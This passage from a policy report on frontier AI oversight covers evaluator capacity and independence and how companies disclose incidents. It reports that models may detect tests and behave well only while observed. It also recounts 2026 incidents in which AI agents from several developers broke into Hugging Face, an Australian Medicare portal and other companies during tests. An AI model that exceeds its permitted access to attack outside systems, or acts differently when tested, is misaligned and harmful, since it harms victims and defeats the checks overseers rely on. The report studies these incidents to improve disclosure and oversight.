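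The American government set up its own voluntary scheme in 2026. On 2 June, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI, Trump signed an order that provides for reviews of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). By early August, the administration had finished a testing framework with those three companies and Meta, under which testing can start up to 30 days before public release. A review of 20 working days takes 28 days, so it would just fit. But if one team of testers received two models on the same day, it couldn't give both a full review before release.

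### What the evaluators themselves doubt

A standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days, but evaluators often get much less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to review OpenAI's Astra model in five working days, got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research says that 10 to 14 days' notice is common.

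Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. The companies decide who gets access, so an evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators therefore have a coordination problem too. Each might refuse a four-day review if it knew the others would also refuse. Their voluntary standard gives them a number to insist on, but so far it has mainly helped readers see how far short of it a review fell.

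Independence is another worry. On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for "meaningfully independent" evaluators that have no other significant business with frontier companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, which on a strict reading would disqualify it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test, that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture could more easily pass that test because it is large enough to do without Anthropic's money.

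METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products for free, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such overlaps are hard to avoid because the people who know enough to do the work will usually have met.

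Doubts about method would remain even with more independence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control of AI, says it is very difficult to know whether test results are informative outside the test setting. Models may also detect a test and behave better during it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of many agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still considers evaluations some of the best evidence the industry has about safety, and Mallen thinks they have given fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing hidden long-term goals.

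Outsiders can see when one company doesn't deliver. But if all six models recognise the same test and behave well only while it runs, all six clean reports will be wrong, and no quorum or deadline will reveal the error. Using different methods for different companies would reduce that danger but make the results harder to compare.

### Six companies and two teams

The signatories are drawing on a small pool of evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide, many of which do not do every kind of test. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture plans to work with other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

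Confidentiality further shrinks the pool of evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. An evaluator with two clients may therefore need two separate teams.

Suppose all six signatories need a review, only two teams are qualified, and each review takes four weeks. All six companies hand over everything on the first day. The first two reviews finish in week 4, the next two in week 8, and the last two in week 12. The last two companies finish eight weeks after the first two, although every company was ready on time and both teams worked without a break.

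If the reviews start on 31 December, the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor, they finish on 28 January, 25 February and 25 March. Only two of the six board committees would have an outside review by 31 January. The other four would have to meet without one or meet late. An outsider who counted finished reviews on 31 January would find none for four of the six signatories, and might think those signatories were deliberately delaying.

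Embedded assessments would make the queue much longer. If two teams each spent four months at each company, as Apollo's will at OpenAI, the last two companies would wait eight months for evaluators to arrive and a year for results.

### Rules that would shorten or explain the wait

The table compares some ways of organising the same six reviews.

| Arrangement | Full reviews finish in weeks | Every company has at least a short report by |
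|---|---|---|
| Two teams, one company at a time | 4, 8 and 12 | Week 12 |
| Two teams, with one-week provisional reports first | 6, 9 and 12 | Week 3 |
| Three teams | 4 and 8 | Week 8 |
| Six teams | 4 | Week 4 |

Provisional reports make the first findings available sooner without delaying the last review. Each team spends a week at each of its three companies, publishes its findings, and then returns to each for three more weeks. This delays the first full reviews by two weeks. Customers might also assume that a week's work had ruled out problems, so the report would have to list what the team had not yet tested.

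A third team saves four weeks, but a fourth or fifth doesn't bring the final date any further forward, because some companies still have to wait for a second round. Government institutes or the signatories themselves could supply a substitute. If each company tested one other in a ring, as OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other in 2025, all six reviews could finish in four weeks. However, companies are unlikely to let a competitor inspect an unreleased model, since Anthropic already redacts METR's reports to keep information from competitors. A ring is more plausible for released models, and if one company failed to do its review, only one other company would go untested.

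Staggered deadlines wouldn't speed anything up, but they would make it reasonable to hold each company to its date. With a single deadline of 31 January, four of the six companies would miss it whatever they did. If two were due on 28 January, two on 25 February and two on 25 March, each could meet its own deadline, and any company that missed it would have to explain why. Someone has to assign the places, because companies may prefer to go last. A lottery would be fair, but starting with the most capable models would be safer.

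The schedule also needs a rule for a company that isn't ready. Suppose one of the first pair hands over its model two weeks late. If the team waits, the two companies behind it finish in weeks 10 and 14 instead of 8 and 12. If the team takes the next company first and the late one second, the next company finishes in week 4, the late one in week 8 and the last still in week 12, so only the late company is delayed, by four weeks.

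To apply such a rule, outsiders need to know who was late. Evaluators could publish each company's report as soon as it is ready, with the dates on which the company handed over its model and the review began and ended. These dates would show whether a company was late because it waited in the queue or because it was slow to hand over its model.

Stricter independence rules would slow the reviews by reducing the number of teams. If Accenture were one of three qualified teams and the signatories excluded it because of its other business with Anthropic, the last reviews would finish in week 12 instead of week 8. The extra month is probably worth it, since outsiders would have good reason to discount a report from an evaluator with a commercial interest in the result.

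## Reporting AI incidents across companies

When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, each party knows only part of what happened. The developer has transcripts of what its model did, a testing contractor knows how it set up the test, a hosting company has traffic logs, and the victim can see the damage.

For several days in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew only part of what had happened in an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by autonomous agents, but the company didn't yet know which model was running them. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later,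 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers.

Even in a single incident, the parties therefore depend on one another's reports, because if one stays silent, the others often can't supply the missing information. Across many incidents, reporting is a threshold promise of the kind described at the start, because analysts need reports from enough companies to find recurring faults.

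One report can also prompt others. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this led Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins, all during tests involving Irregular, a security contractor. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it alerted the relevant developers in late July. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Google might have taken much longer to learn that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

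The first company to report takes the most risk. After OpenAI's disclosure, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. A company whose incident is still secret can wait to see how officials and customers treat the companies that have reported. This is the first-mover problem from the theory of delay.

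Separate announcements can also mislead the public about the cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the press had treated the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as separate failures until Irregular confirmed that they were all part of one issue. (OpenAI's case here is a smaller one than the Hugging Face attack.) If four companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of such a failure, all four will fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If they all depend on one contractor that has a 10% chance per year of making a mistake that affects all of them, they will all fail in the same year about once every ten years. Somebody has to compare the four reports to find out whether the failures share a cause.

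### Five cases and their delays

| Case (2026) | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who was said to be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | The victim found it first | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI; an inquiry is also examining the government's monitoring |
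| Anthropic tests | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July; one of three victims still not reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Meta test | May | Irregular told Meta in late July | No date given | 5 August | Irregular |
| Google tests | May | Irregular told Google in late July | No date given | 18 September | Irregular, which referred to issues "on our end" |

The May dates come from Constantin, who places all the Irregular cases in that month, although Anthropic dates its earliest case to April. The ranges below allow for uncertainty about the exact day.

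| Case | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Days from event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5 at most | 0 | 5 |
| Medicare portal | 54 at most | 29 at least | 97 |
| Anthropic tests (earliest) | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Meta test | About two to three months | Unknown | 66–96 |
| Google tests | About two to three months | Unknown | 110–140 |

The longest delay usually came before anyone knew about the incident. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected the intruder on its own, and its case became public fastest. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A deadline for reporting known incidents would not have shortened those months of delay.

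After discovering the incidents, the companies disclosed them at very different speeds. Anthropic took three days to notify victims and six to go public. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular.

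These five cases can't show how long a typical incident stays hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still secret. Two of the five came out through the press. Meta confirmed its case on the day The Information reported it, and Google confirmed its own after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

### Shared fault and shifted blame

A company can name a partner in an incident report without shifting blame if it also describes its own part. Anthropic's account is the clearest example of shared fault. The company attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular about the test setup, and lists checks that either of them could have made. It also says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

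Meta's first statement was more one-sided. Its spokesperson attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular agreed that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, which supports the accusation. But Anthropic had acknowledged that its own closer monitoring might have caught the error, and the same may be true of Meta. Meta issued its one-paragraph statement during an investigation and promised a full retrospective, so the statement is weak evidence that it was trying to escape blame. OpenAI also attributed one of its incidents to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

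Google gave a different reason for its silence. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. In Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's Heather Adkins says that the company made sure the three victims knew and that Gemini stopped in each case. However, one of Anthropic's models also stopped by itself after breaking into a real company, and Anthropic published that incident along with the others. The two companies seem to have defined a reportable incident differently, and without a shared definition, Google could stay silent without breaking any promise.

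Irregular was in the best position to connect the cases, but the developers were its clients. *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other AI labs. Irregular later published a statement on its findings and plans, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Woodward, an outside expert, told The Record that the statement included no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes, and gave outsiders no criteria for checking them.

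The Medicare case involved delays on both sides. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, based on documents tabled in parliament, that the agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on the fifth day, and rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office heard on the ninth day.

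The breach was announced 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the government had the warning for the last 14. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. His criticism was therefore well founded and not simply an attempt to shift blame. With a dated record, outsiders can work out which party was responsible for each part of a delay, instead of having to suspect everyone involved in a joint failure.

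Whoever sets the scope of an investigation also influences where it finds fault. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It says one of its teams had seen related misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Yet OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore depend on OpenAI's account of the weeks when it might have prevented the attack.

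### Planning to respond together

Mengesha argued on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's notice, that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures. The policies specify when a company must test or withhold a model, but contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators should work together once prevention has failed. These parties have no shared vocabulary, no agreed route for passing on a warning, and little idea of how the others will react. They may have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

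The Medicare documents show, for example, that nine days after OpenAI's email, a ministerial staffer texted to ask whether Services Australia had involved the country's AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that it hadn't, because it had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

Mengesha attributes the gap mostly to the mismatch between private costs and shared benefits described at the start, and adds that vague plans leave managers more freedom. The paper recommends three things that other dangerous fields already have:

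- **Precommitment.** The parties promise in advance to notify one another. The International Health Regulations, for example, set time limits for countries to report possible health emergencies.
- **Shared protocols.** Everyone uses compatible procedures and terms, as nuclear operators do with the international scale for rating accidents.
- **Standing venues.** A permanent body brings the parties together, as designated US agencies do for each sector of critical infrastructure.

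Under a "Scenario Response Registry", a public authority would write scenarios, such as a model attacking a hospital during a test. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies with better plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when their stated conditions were met could forfeit a bond.

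A registry might have caught the mailbox problem in advance, because OpenAI would have had to state in its plan which address it meant to use. The registry would also be useful if only some companies joined, since each plan removes some uncertainty. Mengesha suggests that transparency alone may help substantially. That seems right for a coordination problem, but if a company would rather not disclose incidents, the bond would matter more than the plan.

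Nobody has tested the registry. Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, that officials might mistake a filed plan for actual preparation, and that companies or officials might influence which scenarios the authority includes. A plan also can't start until somebody notices the incident.

### Existing channels and legal duties

The Frontier Model Forum already gives its members a way to warn each other. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. All four developers with an Irregular incident belong to the Forum.

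The agreement is confidential among the members, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone used it in July. It also creates no public duty to report by a particular date, so a member that says nothing faces no visible consequence. Even a perfect exchange within the Forum would have left out Irregular and the victims. Anthropic says it told them, and it publicly appeals to other developers to search their own records.

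The law requires only limited reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Medicare breach probably falls outside it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether that clause covers behaviour during a test.

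The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it sets deadlines according to the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
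| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A five-day limit counted from 12 August would have required a report on the Medicare breach by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email. The EU rules may not apply to an internal agent that broke into an Australian system, so the comparison only illustrates how much sooner they require a report.

Both sets of rules direct information to officials, but neither requires a developer to warn a rival that uses the same contractor, the kind of help Meta and Google most needed in July. California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. These could reveal trends but would come too late to help anyone respond to a particular fault.

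### How software companies disclose shared flaws

Software companies face a similar problem when a flaw in a common component affects many products. If one vendor publishes its fix early, attackers can study it to learn how to attack everyone else's customers. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
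2. The coordinator works out which vendors have the flaw and tells them.
3. The vendors accept an embargo, a promise to publish nothing until fixes are ready.
4. Everyone releases fixes and a public notice on the same day.
5. If a vendor isn't ready by a fixed deadline, the coordinator normally publishes anyway.

Without a disclosure deadline, the slowest vendor would determine how long all customers stayed at risk. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, with 14 more if a fix is almost ready. The CERT Coordination Center's usual limit is 45 days.

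Under the random finishing times from the start of this report, if each vendor takes a month on average, six vendors will all meet a 90-day deadline 74% of the time, and sixteen will do so 44% of the time. Otherwise, the deadline spares the other vendors from waiting but exposes the slow vendor's customers. The threat of publication works because the coordinator doesn't need anyone's permission to publish.

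Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws that could let a program read another program's secrets, were unusually hard for this system to handle. Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017. Makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services all had to produce fixes, so the parties extended the embargo to 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

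The embargo ended six days early. Programmers had noticed hurried, poorly explained changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, and in late December an AMD engineer's public message hinted at the reason. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day. The largest companies had most of their fixes ready and released them ahead of schedule. Some smaller cloud providers had not been part of the embargo and had to start work when the news broke. Intel had not warned the US government's computer emergency team either.

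Long embargoes among many parties are hard to keep. If each party has a 1% chance per month of leaking the secret, six parties will keep it for three months 83% of the time, while sixteen will keep it for seven months only 32% of the time. The Spectre and Meltdown leak came partly from the repair work, which programmers had to do in public.

### A staged timetable for AI incidents

An AI incident differs from a software flaw in two ways. First, the victim has already suffered a break-in and needs to know immediately, so an embargo should never delay telling the victim. Second, a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually wants credit for it, while a developer that discovers a break-in by its own model may prefer to keep it quiet. The disclosure deadline therefore has to run from when any party finds good evidence of an incident, not from when the developer says it is ready.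 By 18 September, OpenAI had reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, which leaves OpenAI to decide which incidents are ready.

The timetable below is illustrative, and no company or government has adopted it. Day 0 is the day any party finds good evidence that a model has entered outside systems without permission.

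| By day | Step | If a party misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finder tells a coordinator, and everyone involved keeps their records | Any other party, or an embedded evaluator, may report instead |
| 3 | The developer contacts each victim's security staff directly | The coordinator contacts them |
| 7 | The coordinator warns other developers that use the same contractor or setup | The contractor must warn them itself |
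| 14 | All affected companies publish a short joint notice with dates but no technical details | The coordinator publishes and names any company that hasn't confirmed its part |
| 45 | Each party files its own account, including what it could have checked | The coordinator marks the account as missing |
| 90 | The coordinator publishes a full report, including unresolved disagreements | It publishes what it has |

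A joint notice removes most of the penalty for going first. A company that is still uncertain about what happened can meet the short deadline by confirming on day 14 that there was an incident and explaining it later. Early accounts will contain mistakes, but Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that corrections are not a failure of public reporting as long as companies date them instead of silently changing their claims.

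The Irregular incidents are a good test because they involved several developers. Day 0 would be 24 July, when Anthropic identified its three break-ins. Anthropic notified victims on day 3, 27 July, although it couldn't reach one of them. Irregular's warnings to other developers in late July would have met the day 7 deadline, 31 July, or come very close. Both Anthropic and Meta had gone public by day 14, 7 August. Meta was still investigating when it did, which suggests that two weeks is long enough for a basic confirmation.

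Google would have missed that deadline by 42 days. Under the fallback rule, the coordinator would have named Google on 7 August as a company that had not confirmed its part, and the public would have learned six weeks sooner that the contractor's error had affected Google too. Customers of all the companies could also have seen from the beginning that the incidents had the same cause.

But the coordinator could have named Google only if it knew Google was involved, and on 7 August Irregular was still declining to say who else the problem had affected. The timetable would have failed where the real disclosures did unless Irregular's clients had agreed in advance to let it report to the coordinator. Developers could put that permission into every testing contract before the next incident. The timetable also wouldn't have shortened the two to three months or more before Anthropic looked through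 its test runs. To shorten that delay, the developers or Irregular would have had to search test records routinely.
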